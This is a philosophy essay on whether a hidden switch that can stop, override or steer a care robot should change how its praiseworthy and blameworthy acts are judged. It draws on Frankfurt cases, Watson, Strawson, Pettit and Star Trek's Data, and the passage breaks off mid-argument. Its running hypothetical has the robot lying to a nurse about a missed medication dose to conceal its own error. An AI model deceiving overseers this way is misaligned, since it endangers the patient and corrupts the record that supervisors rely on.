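# Whether a hidden switch that disables a machine's apparent agency should change how its behaviour is judged morally

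## What is being asked when a machine turns out to have a hidden switch?

Apparent agency is behaviour that looks as if it comes from a machine's own aims and reasons, whether or not it does. People praise and blame machines that behave this way, and the mock-jury study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that they even attribute culpable states of mind to them. The problem of the hidden switch arises when someone discovers that such a machine has always contained a concealed control that can stop it, make it obey or steer it. The problem draws on an old debate about when people are responsible for what they do, and a newer one about whether an artificial thing can be a moral agent, meaning something whose conduct can properly be judged right or wrong as its own.

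Suppose a robot has spent a year caring for an elderly patient at home. In the spring it found her lost purse and returned it with the money still inside, remarking that she must have been worried. The patient was grateful. In the autumn it missed one of her doses of medicine and told the visiting nurse that it had given it. The nurse found the untouched pill a day later and was angry with the robot rather than with its maker. Then a technician found a control inside the casing that nobody in the household knew about. What to conclude from this depends on what the control does, and there are at least five possibilities.

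| Control | What it does | What happened during the year |
|---|---|---|
| Stop switch | Halts the robot altogether | Nobody pressed it |
| Obedience switch | Suspends the robot's own choosing and makes it follow any order | Nobody pressed it |
| Standby device | Forces a certain choice if the robot is about to choose otherwise, and does nothing else | It ran all year and never intervened |
| Operator control | Lets a person select the robot's acts as they happen | An employee of the manufacturer selected both the return of the purse and the lie |
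| Display switch | Removes the signs of deliberation, such as hesitation and stated reasons, and leaves the conduct unchanged | Nobody used it until the technician tried it |

Suppose the manufacturer set the standby device to guarantee that the robot would return other people's property and hide its own errors. All year the device checked what the robot was about to do, and each time the robot was already going to do what the manufacturer wanted.

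Only the operator control played a part in the purse's return or the lie. In the other four versions, the robot's own mechanism, the process inside it that produces its behaviour, ran undisturbed on both days, and the technician has learned of something that could have happened to it. Much of the dispute is about whether such unused possibilities matter.

Teofasa, a member of the online Philosophy Forum, once posed a simpler case. An android looks, feels and thinks like a human being, has a will of its own, and lives free of anyone's commands unless someone flips a switch. It cannot resist having the switch flipped, and afterwards it obeys every order without question. Teofasa asked whether the android is free, and whether it deserves freedom or human rights.

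The first reply was that the switch "changes nothing", because humans have switches too: drugs and alterations to the brain can leave a person unable to resist commands. Another member thought that a truly free android would be free to have the switch removed, so this one was designed to be unfree. Someone denied it human rights because those belong to the human species. Someone else compared it to a slave, whose capacity for freedom was reason enough to free him. One member asked whether the android, the person who threw the switch or the manufacturer should be jailed after a killing. The member who had replied first said that whoever gives the orders is responsible while the switch is on, and that the android is as responsible as a human would be while it is off.

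A handful of forum posters can't show what people in general think, and the android's switch was not hidden, so nobody in the thread had a year of praise and blame to reconsider. But the replies disagree less than they seem to. One is about freedom, another about rights, and another about prison, so a reader could consistently accept several of them.

### Four questions

The care robot raises at least four questions:

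- Was the act good or bad?
- Was it the machine's own act?
- Can anyone hold the machine to account for it?
- Can anyone wrong the machine itself?

The control matters least when judging whether the act was good or bad. Whichever device the technician found, the patient got her purse back, and the nurse left with a false record of what her patient had taken. Someone who judges acts partly by their motives will want to know more before praising the return of the purse. Judging what happened also doesn't settle whether anyone deserves praise or blame. The philosopher Susan Wolf, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, held that to find someone worthy of praise or blame is to judge the individual, and to do so more seriously than one judges what happened.

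If an operator in the manufacturer's office was controlling the robot, the lie did just as much harm, but the operator is the obvious candidate for the liar. The robot would still have caused the nurse's false belief, as a loudspeaker might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates causal from moral responsibility with the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but she may deserve no blame for it.

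If there was no operator and the lie came from the robot's own mechanism, it may show something about the robot, for instance that it puts its record ahead of the patient's safety. It might still make no sense to demand an apology from the robot or penalise it. Similarly, a very young child's fib is the child's own, but hardly anyone thinks the child must answer for it as an adult would.

Whether anyone can wrong the robot is a question about its moral status. An infant has moral status but isn't responsible for what it does. Torrance's *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents* likewise distinguishes full moral agents from fitting objects of moral concern, although the "organic" view it sets out holds that humanoid robots built on current computational technology are neither. Given that distinction, the robot might not be to blame for the lie, yet throwing the obedience switch could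 still wrong it. Something could also be a moral agent without having moral status. As Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, theorists of group agency often count corporations as moral agents without thinking them conscious, and few people worry about making a corporation suffer.

### Attribution and accountability

Gary Watson's *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996) is the standard treatment of the gap between doing something as one's own act and having to answer for it. Watson was replying to Wolf, who had argued that tracing conduct to a person's "real self", roughly their values and the desires they endorse, gives only a superficial kind of responsibility, because a traumatic childhood might have produced those values. Watson answered that there are two kinds of responsibility and that neither is superficial.

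Attribution (Watson calls it "attributability") is the judgement that an act was the agent's own and shows something about her. It is correct when the act comes from values and ends she has adopted, and it supports appraisals such as "cowardly" or "generous". Luvisotto (2023), in *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, retells Watson's example of a friend who betrays her ideals by choosing a dull, secure occupation over a riskier and more enriching one. Other people may think her cowardly, but she owes them no apology, because how she leads her life is nobody else's business.

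To be accountable for an act is to be an appropriate target of blame, punishment or a demand to answer for it. Accountability involves other people, who make demands and respond adversely when someone fails to meet them. Because these responses can burden a person heavily, they raise a question of fairness, and fairness requires that the person had control. Watson holds that it is unfair to impose sanctions on people who had no reasonable opportunity to avoid them. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, states the test in terms of benefits as well as sanctions, so it applies to both the purse and the lie.

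A nurse who says "that was deceitful" attributes the lie to the robot. If she adds "and you owe me an explanation", she is holding it to account, and she also needs some reason to think that the robot had a fair chance to tell the truth.

A hypnotised person is usually said not to be responsible because she lacked control. Watson argues that, for attribution, lack of control matters only as a sign that the conduct did not come from her. If so, a hidden control in the robot's casing is not enough reason to withdraw the judgement that the lie was the robot's own. Anyone who withdraws it also has to explain how the control disconnected the lie from the robot's own ends, if it had any.

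The purse and the lie may call for different judgements even if we consider only accountability. On Wolf's view, as Watson describes it, a responsible agent is one who can respond to the relevant reasons. Someone who responds to them and so acts well deserves praise, even if she was psychologically incapable of acting otherwise, while someone who cannot respond to them does not deserve blame. If the robot's mechanism could register reasons for honesty about property but not about its own errors, then on Wolf's view the patient could keep her gratitude but the nurse should give up her anger.

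Some philosophers reject the division. Luvisotto reports that Angela Smith recognises just one kind of responsibility, accountability. Those who agree with Smith will find it harder to say both that the lie was the robot's own and that nobody may hold the robot to account for it.

### Resentment and repair

Watson's talk of demands and adverse responses owes much to P. F. Strawson, who approached responsibility through people's feelings about how others treat them. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) observes that when someone treads on your hand, it hurts as much if he was trying to help as if he acted from contempt, but only the contempt provokes real resentment. Resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar feelings are reactive attitudes, which are responses to the good or ill will of someone we treat as a responsible agent.

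Strawson distinguishes pleas that soften resentment by changing how we see the injury, such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed", from those that change how we see the person who caused it, such as "He's only a child". The first kind leaves him a fully responsible agent. Watson later called pleas of ignorance or accident excuses, and pleas of immaturity or derangement exemptions. Strawson also mentions a man acting under post-hypnotic suggestion, who "wasn't himself" for a time. An obedience switch in the on position resembles that case, except that it can be made to last as long as somebody likes. Operator control fits the scheme badly, because all of Strawson's pleas presuppose an agent to excuse or exempt, and a live operator puts that in doubt.

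Strawson calls the alternative to the reactive attitudes the objective attitude. People take it towards a being they mean to manage, cure or train. It can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude, and people can fight with such a being but not quarrel with it. A technician who has opened a robot's casing normally takes this attitude. That proves little about the robot because, as Strawson stresses, people can also take it towards normal adults, for reasons of policy, out of curiosity, or to escape the strains of involvement.

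The household's year of gratitude and anger proves little either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites critics who complain that, on one reading, Strawson's approach places a community's practices of blame beyond criticism merely because they are its practices. Strawson was also writing about relations among human beings, so extending the reactive attitudes to a care robot requires an argument that his lecture does not give.

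### The usual conditions on moral agency

One way to supply that argument is to list what a moral agent needs and check the robot against the list. Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, describes two capacities as generally accepted requirements. The first is the ability to choose acts freely, which requires at least that the agent be the direct cause of its own behaviour. A person whom someone else injects with a drug that causes uncontrollable rage has not freely chosen what he then does. The second is knowing right from wrong. For Himma, this means understanding moral concepts and basic principles, such as the wrongness of intentionally harming people, recognising the facts that make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. He thinks both capacities presuppose consciousness, since praise and punishment seem pointless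 for something that can't feel pride or shame.

Semler's list is more detailed: the capacity for intentional action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She argues that a being could have all of these without any conscious experience. Responsiveness, on her account, requires that the agent would have decided differently if different reasons had been salient. For the robot, the test could be whether it would still have lied if the patient could not have survived without the missed dose. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, traces the two traditional conditions to Aristotle and doubts that anyone can verify them, even in other people. He therefore ascribes responsibility by appearance, which opens the dispute over whether behaviour or mechanism should matter.

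The five controls bear on different items in these lists. A stop switch seems to affect none of them, although a prosecutor in *Star Trek* switches off the android Data in court to argue otherwise. The obedience switch and the standby device raise doubts about free choice. Operator control raises doubts about every item, because any grasp of right and wrong shown in returning the purse may have been the operator's. The display switch raises doubts about understanding. The robot's pauses and stated reasons had persuaded the household that it weighed right against wrong, but the technician has now watched it do the same work without them.

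### Past conduct and future conduct

The technician's discovery is evidence about the past year, and it also gives somebody a new power over what the robot does from now on. The balance between these two effects depends on the kind of control discovered. Discovering an operator changes the account of what happened with the purse and the lie. Discovering an obedience switch that nobody ever pressed reveals something about how the robot was built, but doesn't change what happened on those two days. The household could, however, command the robot from now on. If the robot lies to the nurse again next month and the patient's family had the switch within reach, the nurse may have a complaint against the family that she could not have made before.

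Using the switch can also affect how we judge the machine's earlier conduct. Antony Duff's chapter *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* argues that holding a person answerable depends on his capacities when he is called to answer as well as when he acted, and that those who call him to answer must be ready to listen to what he says. Suppose the robot lied in October through its own mechanism, and the family flips the obedience switch in November. The lie may still be the robot's own. But if the nurse now orders the robot to explain itself, it will say whatever her order calls for, and there may no longer be anything present that could answer her.

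Some theories of responsibility give the future much more weight than this. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that the question of who is responsible is only a question of where to apply a motive so that reward and punishment improve later conduct. A follower of Schlick would treat the discovery of the switch chiefly as showing a better way to intervene, since using it may change the machine's behaviour when scolding does not. R. Jay Wallace objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that theories of this type leave out the attitude at the centre of blame, which looks back to a particular agent and what that agent did. The nurse is angry about what the machine did in October, and guaranteeing truthful reports from November onwards would not settle whether her anger was justified.

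## Does being easy to switch off show that the machine was never an agent?

A stop switch that nobody pressed had no effect on the care robot during its year in the house, but finding one can still make the whole year look like a sham. The best-known version of that thought comes from "The Measure of a Man", a 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. A scientist called Maddox wants to take apart Data, an android who serves as a starship officer in Starfleet, so that he can build more androids like him. Data refuses and resigns, but Maddox objects that Data is Starfleet's property and therefore cannot resign. At the hearing, Data's friend Commander Riker has to argue Maddox's side, because the judge, Captain Louvois, will otherwise rule against Data at once.

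Riker argues largely by demonstration. As DeCandido's *Star Trek* rewatch (2011) recounts the scene, he has Data bend a steel bar, removes Data's forearm, and finally turns him off. "Pinocchio is broken", he declares in the wording of TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*, and "his strings have been cut". He leaves Louvois to fill in the reasoning, which seems to go like this:

1. Someone can end all of Data's behaviour by pressing a switch.
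2. If someone can end all of a thing's behaviour by pressing a switch, none of that behaviour was ever the thing's own action.
3. So none of Data's behaviour was ever his own action.

The hearing was about whether Data could refuse Maddox, which has more to do with moral status than with praise and blame. But if the argument worked, it would also rule out judging the care robot morally for its honesty about the purse and its lie about the pill. The first premise is true of Data, since Louvois has just watched Riker switch him off. The second is faulty because what a person can do to Data now doesn't show what Data was doing all along.

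Riker's comparison of Data to a puppet makes it look easier than it is to infer from the switch that Data was never an agent. A puppeteer moves a puppet through its strings, so if the puppet collapses when someone cuts them, that is good evidence that the strings had been moving it. But nobody had been moving Data through his switch, and pressing it interrupted whatever was already moving him. Pinocchio is also an odd choice for Riker's purpose, since he walks without strings. The rest of Riker's speech concerns who wrote Data's software and built his body, which is a different argument and would apply equally to an android with no switch.

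A more modest defence of the second premise treats the switch as evidence rather than proof. Louvois calls Data a toaster earlier in the episode, and nearly everything that people have ever switched off has been something like a toaster. So perhaps a switch should at least lower our confidence. By how much depends on how often agents and non-agents have switches:

odds of agency after finding the switch = odds before × (chance that an agent would have one ÷ chance that a non-agent would have one)

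A cautious manufacturer would fit a stop switch to a care robot whether or not the robot had real agency. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 in 100 robots with real agency have a switch, and 95 in 100 robots without agency have one. Someone who thought a robot had a 50 per cent chance of being an agent would, on learning that it had a switch, lower that estimate to just under 49 per cent. The switch would be strong evidence only if the two rates were far apart, and it is hard to see why they would be.

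### Stopping people and bulls

An anaesthetist can stop a surgeon about as thoroughly as Riker stopped Data, and nobody concludes that the surgeon was never an agent. *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans* describes general anaesthesia as a controlled and reproducible way of disturbing consciousness and cognition. Afterwards, according to *Distinct and Dissociable EEG Networks Are Associated With Recovery of Cognitive Function*, the brain can restore functions from movement to reasoning and memory. Recovery may not always be complete, since some animal studies suggest that anaesthetics can cause lasting impairment. Hospitals anaesthetise people every day, so the comparison doesn't depend on a few unusual subjects.

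Someone on Riker's side could answer that anaesthesia is nothing like a switch. It takes drugs and training, and it works on a body that nobody designed to be stoppable. Researchers also don't fully understand where in the brain anaesthetics act to remove consciousness, as *Claustrum modulates behavioral sensitivity and EEG activity of propofol anesthesia* acknowledges. It isn't obvious why these differences should matter. How easily a process can be stopped is a measure of its vulnerability, and a surgeon would not become less of an agent if chemists invented a drug that could anaesthetise her faster. But there is a human case that looks much more like a switch.

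Koubeissi (2014), in *Electrical stimulation of a small brain area reversibly disrupts consciousness*, reports on a 54-year-old woman with severe epilepsy. Doctors had placed electrodes deep in her brain and were testing what each one did. One lay between the left claustrum, a thin sheet of grey matter, and the neighbouring insula. Passing current through it stopped all her voluntary behaviour, but stimulating other electrodes within five millimetres did not. Kurada, Bayat and colleagues (2019), in *The Claustrum in Relation to Seizures and Electrical Stimulation*, add that the current was 14 milliamps, applied for three to ten seconds at a time, and that weaker currents did not have this effect. During stimulation she stared blankly, stopped reading and ignored commands. When the current ended, she went on reading from the same sentence, with no memory of the gap. The doctors got the same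 result the next day.

George Washington University's *GW Researchers Disrupt Consciousness With Electrical Stimulation* describes the woman as upright and awake throughout, so she had not simply fainted. In one test she could repeat the first two words Koubeissi said to her but did not know there had been a third.

It is unclear what this case shows about the claustrum. Atilgan, Doody and colleagues (2022), in *Human lesions and animal studies link the claustrum to perception*, point out that the electrode was near the claustrum, not in it, and that surgeons had already removed part of the woman's temporal lobe on the same side. They also describe a study of five patients whose electrodes partly overlapped with the claustrum. Four felt odd sensations, such as pressure in the mouth or hot flashes, but none reported a change in awareness. The current in that study was weaker and briefer, which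 may explain the difference. Kurada and colleagues, who include Koubeissi, consider the evidence insufficient for a solid hypothesis about what the claustrum does.

These doubts matter a great deal to the claim that the claustrum is the brain's switch for consciousness, but much less to Riker's argument. His second premise covers everything that someone can stop with a switch, so one counterexample refutes it, whichever tissue the current reached. The woman is a counterexample because she herself was reading before the doctor pressed the button. She went on breathing and sitting up afterwards, so Riker could narrow the premise to switches that stop everything. But then he would have to explain why stopping her breath as well would have shown that she had never been reading.

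However, the comparison with her only removes a bad argument against the robot's agency. It does not support the view that the robot is an agent, because everyone already had ample reason to regard her as one, and nobody has comparable reasons for the robot.

José Delgado's experiment with a charging bull looks even more like Riker's demonstration, because Delgado did it by radio and in front of an audience. Delgado was a Spanish-born scientist at Yale who studied the brain circuits behind aggression. He worked with the bulls in 1964 on a ranch in Córdoba but never formally published the results. The fullest account is an article he wrote in 1981 for an encyclopaedia of bullfighting, which Marzullo (2017) translates and examines in *The Missing Manuscript of Dr. Jose Delgado´s Radio Controlled Bulls*. In the article, Delgado describes two bulls but never states how many he used in all.

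The famous bull was called Lucero. When Delgado sent a current of one milliamp into the caudate nucleus or the thalamus, two structures deep in the brain, Lucero stopped mid-charge and stood still, blinking and breathing normally. Delgado then got behind a wooden barrier and turned the current off, and Lucero charged again and rammed the barrier. On one occasion the transmitter failed and the bull reached him, but he escaped with only a fright.

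Delgado believed that he had switched off the bull's aggression. Marzullo thinks this goes too far, because the structures he stimulated also help to plan movement. If someone blocks your arm by stimulating your brain as you throw a punch, you may be as angry as before. Lucero charged again immediately, which fits Marzullo's reading. But Delgado wrote in an earlier book that repeated stimulation left the animals tolerant of people for several minutes, and that fits his own view. Nobody can now settle the matter, because Delgado recorded no other signs of aggression, such as heart rate, and apparently never examined the brains to see where the electrodes had been.

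On either reading, the bull was charging of its own accord until the current came on. This is evidence about animal action, not moral agency, because nobody thinks a bull is morally responsible for charging. But the dispute shows that "stopping" can mean two things. A switch might block the robot's speech while the process producing a lie continues inside, or it might stop that process too.

Osmundsen (1965), in *'Matador' With a Radio Stops Wired Bull*, made the experiment sound like obedience, telling readers of the *New York Times* that after a second button press the bull "obediently" turned right and trotted away, obeying commands in its brain. The responses of the other bull, Cayetano, suggest a cruder effect. Current on the left side of its brain turned its head to the left, and stronger current made it walk in circles. A robot controlled by an obedience switch, by contrast, would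 have to understand an order and work out how to carry it out.

Some bullfighting purists worried that matadors might secretly wire their bulls. Delgado replied that nobody could hide the equipment on the animal's head. If a matador had managed it, though, spectators who found out would have changed their opinion of him far more than their opinion of the bull. The bull would have been just as fierce, but a man with a transmitter in his pocket needs less courage, even if he never uses it. Similarly, a hidden stop switch in a care robot may be better evidence about the company that sold the robot as a trustworthy companion than about the robot itself.

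### Absent and suspended capacities

Riker's second premise is wrong because it treats a suspended capacity as one that was never there. Aristotle drew a related distinction in *On the Soul*, between someone who could learn grammar and someone who already knows it but isn't using it. A practical way to tell a suspended capacity from an absent one is to look at what it takes to get it working. The woman with epilepsy could read again without lessons when the current stopped, whereas unplugging a toaster and plugging it back in will never make it able to read.

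The household's judgements about the purse and the lie can stand until someone presses the stop switch. While the robot is off, it does nothing that anyone could praise or blame. If the patient misses a dose during that time, the complaint is against whoever turned the robot off and didn't give her the pill. The robot still told the lie in October, just as a dishonest person is still dishonest while asleep. The nurse has to wait until the robot is back on to demand an explanation, as she would have to wait for the sleeper to wake.

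How a machine behaves after a restart depends on what the restart restores. In an earlier episode, "Datalore", Data's hostile twin Lore disables him and takes his place. According to the fan encyclopaedia Memory Alpha, the ship's doctor finds Data on the floor and switches him on, and he sets off with her to stop Lore. He does not need to be taught loyalty again. But a care robot might restart with its factory settings. It would have its original skills but no record of October, so the nurse could not learn about the lie by questioning it. The household therefore needs to ask whether the switch preserves the robot's memory and aims.

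The obedience switch is a harder case, because the robot keeps acting while the switch is on. Something similar happens to Data in the *Star Trek* episode "Brothers", when a homing command from his maker, Dr Soong, causes him to seize control of the ship and travel to Soong's planet. Reactor's *Star Trek* rewatch (2012) notes that after Soong restores him, Data remembers nothing since breaking off mid-sentence in a lift. Whose acts those were is a separate question, but Data could choose before the command and again after Soong restored him, so an hour of perfect obedience is poor evidence that he had never chosen anything.

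An obedience switch might even be weak evidence of agency. If the manufacturer thought the robot needed a device to make it follow any order, the robot presumably didn't always follow orders without one. The evidence is weak because there are simpler explanations. For example, the robot may have been running a fixed cleaning routine that ignored interruptions, and the switch may just cancel that routine.

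The technician could test this by comparing how the robot responds to orders with the switch off and on. Suppose someone orders it to give the patient twice her dose. With the switch off, the robot refuses unless it learns that the doctor has changed the prescription. With the switch on, it agrees either way. Then the switch has suspended something that at least resembles a capacity to respond to reasons. If the robot responds to orders in the same way whether the switch is on or off, there may have been nothing to suspend. The comparison can't show that the robot is a moral agent, since it could respond to a changed prescription without understanding why overdoses are wrong, but it is far more informative than observing that the robot stops moving when it is shut down.

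### When only the deliberation disappears

Of all the controls, the display switch most weakens the case that the robot was an agent, though it looks the least dramatic. The technician's trial of it works like an experiment in which one factor is removed to see whether the result changes. The robot did the same work without its pauses and stated reasons, so they apparently did nothing to produce its conduct.

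When the robot returned the purse, the patient was touched partly by its remark about her worry. If it would have returned the purse in the same way without such a remark, she has lost one of her reasons for thinking it acted out of concern for her. Riker's demonstration doesn't deprive Data's friends of a comparable reason, because their belief that he acted on reasons was never based on his being impossible to switch off.

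The technician can conclude only so much from this test. A person who stops thinking aloud may still be thinking, and the switch may only have stopped the robot from reporting a process that continues inside it. The robot may also have two ways of reaching the same result, one slow and deliberate, and use the quick one when the other isn't available. A morning of routine tasks is also an easy test, since few people deliberate much over making a bed. The technician should try cases in which the reasons conflict, such as a patient who begs the robot not to tell her daughter about a fall. If the robot still acts differently when the reasons are different, something in its mechanism responds to them even with the display off. If it handles every such case badly unless the display is on, the pauses and reasons helped it decide what to do.

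So the display switch casts doubt on a particular body of evidence for the robot's agency, but it does not prove that the robot had none. Unlike the stop switch, it can also cast doubt on evidence from the robot's earlier behaviour. If the hesitation played no part in today's conduct, it may have played no part last spring, provided that nobody has changed the mechanism since.

### Freedom and the person who holds the switch

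Someone could accept all of this and still feel, like one member of the Philosophy Forum, that a being anyone can make obey isn't free, whatever it did when left alone. Philip Pettit, a political philosopher, has given the best-known defence of this general idea. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that freedom is the absence of domination, and that one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary, roughly, when nothing forces the interferer to consider the other's interests. A slave whose kind master leaves him alone is still unfree, because everything he does depends on the master's permission. The obedience switch gives its holder this kind of power over the robot even if the holder never uses it.

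Pettit means a power that someone is more or less ready to use, so it matters who knew about the switch. If the manufacturer knew about it and could reach it, the manufacturer had that power all year. If everyone who knew had died or forgotten, nobody had it until the technician opened the casing, and the robot was freer that year than it will be from now on.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who understand freedom as the absence of interference, hold that an unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that its use is likely. On their view, a robot loses very little freedom if its family is very unlikely to use the switch. Pettit would answer that the robot still depends on the family's goodwill. This seems right for people, who can resent the dependence and may spend their lives trying to please the powerful. It is less clearly right for a machine that may have no view of its situation.

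Even if Pettit is right, his account does not support Riker, because only something that makes choices can have them interfered with and so be dominated. Anyone who complains that the switch makes the robot unfree in Pettit's sense has granted that the robot makes choices, which Riker was trying to deny.

Being dominated does not in itself remove responsibility either. An enslaved man who hides a runaway at great risk to himself deserves credit for his courage. If he informs on the runaway for a reward, others in the same position can resent it. Saying that he can deserve neither praise nor blame because another man claims to own him would insult him, on top of the wrong of enslaving him.

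Domination can still affect how much someone deserves blame, because people under another's power often flatter and conceal things out of fear. If the robot knew about its obedience switch, and hid the missed dose because it expected the family to override it after any mistake, the nurse would have some reason to be less angry. If it didn't know about the switch, it can't have acted from that fear, so a hidden switch excuses less than an open one.

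Pettit's later book, *A Theory of Freedom* (2001), complicates the separation. It explains freedom as fitness to be held responsible, which Pettit thinks depends partly on having relationships in which a person can reason with others and have her reasons count. A robot whose family ends every disagreement by reaching for the switch has no such relationship with them, and the family seems to have no business demanding explanations from it afterwards. This is a reason to doubt their right to blame the robot for what it does under that threat, but not to withdraw the judgement that a lie it told months earlier, when nobody was threatening it, was its own.

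Human beings are easy to stop too, since anyone with a heavy enough stick can do it. Most people are protected from domination because others will object and the law will punish the attacker. Louvois's ruling gives Data this sort of protection. In the version printed in WikiTrek's *The Measure of a Man*, she accepts that Data is a machine, denies that he is Starfleet's property, and admits that she doesn't know whether he has a soul, or whether she does. Then she rules that he is free to choose. Data still has the switch in his back after the ruling, but Maddox no longer has any right to use it.

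### When pressing the switch would be wrong

If the robot has no moral status, nobody can wrong it by using its switches, but they can still wrong other people. Turning it off while it is lifting the patient out of the bath would be reckless. If the family used the obedience switch to make it falsely assure the nurse that the patient had taken all her pills, they would be deceiving the nurse just as if they had told the lie themselves.

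If the robot does have moral status, the stop switch raises much the same issues as anaesthesia. Doctors normally need consent and a good reason, and they must intend to wake the patient. Data similarly chooses who knows about his switch. He shows it to the ship's doctor when she and an engineer are about to examine him, asks her to keep it secret, and, as Memory Alpha quotes him, asks whether she wouldn't do the same. Lore later switches him rapidly on and off to make him shake, as part of a plan to deceive the crew, which is a clear misuse of the switch.

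Riker's case is less clear. *'The Measure of a Man' Demonstrates the Many Forms of Love*, an essay on the official *Star Trek* site, calls what he does "horrible and invasive" but also his best way to protect Data, since Louvois would have ruled against Data if Riker had not argued in earnest. Data later tells him so, and says that he won't forget it. But Riker never asked Data's permission, though he could have done so before the hearing without weakening the demonstration. Data was willing to go through with the trial, so he would probably have agreed. His later thanks may show that the injury was forgivable, but Riker couldn't have counted on them when he switched Data off.

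Emergencies are easier to judge. If the robot is about to inject the wrong drug, anyone nearby should switch it off, just as they should grab the arm of a nurse making the same mistake. That justification ends when the danger has passed. Leaving the robot off for good would need a separate and much stronger reason, because a suspended capacity that is never restored is worth no more to its owner than a destroyed one.

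The obedience switch is harder to justify than the stop switch. Sedating a man prevents him from acting for a while, but giving him a drug that makes him follow orders lets someone use his hands and voice for things he would refuse to do, and he may find out only later what they were. Using the obedience switch briefly to make the robot put the patient down safely could pass the same test as an emergency stop, but using it because the robot keeps disagreeing about the patient's diet could not.

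The family will probably have to decide without knowing whether the robot has moral status. Picard, who defends Data, raises a similar uncertainty in court when he asks what follows if Data is conscious in even the smallest degree. Some precautions are easy. The family can ask the robot before an inspection, turn it off between tasks, and check that a restart will preserve its memory. If it objects and nothing urgent is at stake, they can wait until the technician has found out more. The obedience switch would be a poor way to test whether the objection was serious, since the robot would then agree to anything.

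## Does a control that stood ready but was never used change responsibility?

The standby device in the care robot worked automatically. It checked the robot's choices all year, and it would have made the robot lie about the pill if the robot had been about to tell the nurse the truth. The robot lied without the device intervening, but apparently it could not have done anything else, which seems to excuse it.

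The excuse relies on what Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, called the principle of alternate possibilities, which says that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Philosophers who agreed on little else about free will accepted it, and some thought it true a priori. It mattered most in the dispute about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If determinism means that nobody can do otherwise, then by this principle it leaves nobody responsible for anything. Incompatibilists, unlike compatibilists, think that determinism does rule out responsibility. Frankfurt argued that the principle is false, using a case in which a person, rather than a device, stands ready to intervene.

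### Jones and Black

The principle seems obvious partly because of the examples that come to mind, such as threats, hypnosis and inner compulsion. In each of them, the same thing makes the person act and leaves him no alternative, so it is easy to conclude that the lack of an alternative excuses him. Frankfurt looks for cases in which something removes the alternatives without producing the act.

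Suppose Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. He goes ahead. If Jones is so stubborn that no threat could have moved him, the threat doesn't affect his responsibility. If he was so frightened that he forgot his own decision and acted from fear alone, he is not responsible for the act, though he may be responsible for having decided on it earlier. If he is a reasonable man who would have given in to the threat, but in fact acted only on his earlier decision, Frankfurt thinks we should judge him as if we had never heard of the threat.

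A critic can answer that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. So Frankfurt introduces Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not reveal his own involvement. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will use hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of the brain to make Jones decide and act as Black wants. Frankfurt leaves the method open so that anyone with a theory of what "could have done otherwise" means can pick a method that would rule it out. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

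Cova (2014), in *Frankfurt-Style Cases User Manual*, breaks the argument into steps, which are roughly these:

1. Jones would be responsible for his act if Black did not exist.
2. Black never intervenes, so his presence makes no difference to Jones's responsibility.
3. So Jones is responsible even with Black there.
4. With Black there, Jones could not have done otherwise.
5. So someone can be responsible for an act although he could not have done otherwise.

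Frankfurt supports step 2 by pointing out that if we take Black out of the story, Jones does the same thing for the same reasons. Black's readiness to step in doesn't help explain why Jones acted, so Frankfurt sees no reason to consider it when judging him. He instead proposes a narrower principle, that someone is excused for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, shows why the word "only" matters in Frankfurt's principle by comparing two drug addicts, both content with their addiction. One takes the drug only because he believes that resisting would be hopeless. The other takes it because he wants it, and may not know that he couldn't resist. The principle excuses the first addict but not the second.

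### From Jones to the robot

A standby device can easily replace Black. Frankfurt says that a machine programmed to do what Black does would serve just as well, and in Fischer's version a computer monitors Jones's brain and would intervene if he inclined towards voting for Carter instead of Reagan. Replacing Jones with a robot is harder, because Step 1 then needs a defence that it doesn't need when Jones is an ordinary adult. If the robot was never a moral agent, it was not responsible for the lie, whether or not the device was present.

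So Frankfurt's argument shows only that the robot is exactly as responsible for the lie as it would have been if the manufacturer had never fitted the device. The robot could be fully responsible or not responsible at all. Either way, the device alone gives the household no reason to take back their gratitude for the purse or their anger about the lie.

Before relying on the comparison, the technician should confirm that the device had no effect on the robot. It was running all year, and its checks might have affected the robot's behaviour. For example, if they used up processing time and made the robot cut its deliberation short, the device helped to produce the lie without forcing it. The technician could disconnect the device, give a copy of the robot the same inputs as in October, and see whether it lies in the same way. Frankfurt admits that it would be very hard to know whether a threatened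 man acted on his own decision or on the threat, but this may be easier to establish for a machine that keeps good records.

It also matters whether the robot knew about the device. A robot that never considered being honest because it thought "I can't tell the truth anyway" would resemble the addict who has given up. The care robot does not have this excuse for the October lie because its device was hidden. It could have the excuse later if the technician tells it what is inside its casing.

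### The mechanism that actually operated

Frankfurt's argument is that we should ignore Black, but it leaves largely open what we should look at instead. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza have developed the best-known answer, which Fischer (2010) introduces in *Precis of My Way* with two cars. In the first, the driver steers right and could have steered left. In the second, the steering is faulty and would have taken the car right whichever way the driver turned the wheel. He turns it right anyway, so the fault never comes into play. Both drivers have *guidance control*, because each guides his car to the right. Only the first driver also has *regulative control*, the power to guide his car somewhere else. Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance control.

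The driver of the faulty car could still have tried to turn left. Black is meant to remove even that alternative, because he would step in at the first inclination to do otherwise.

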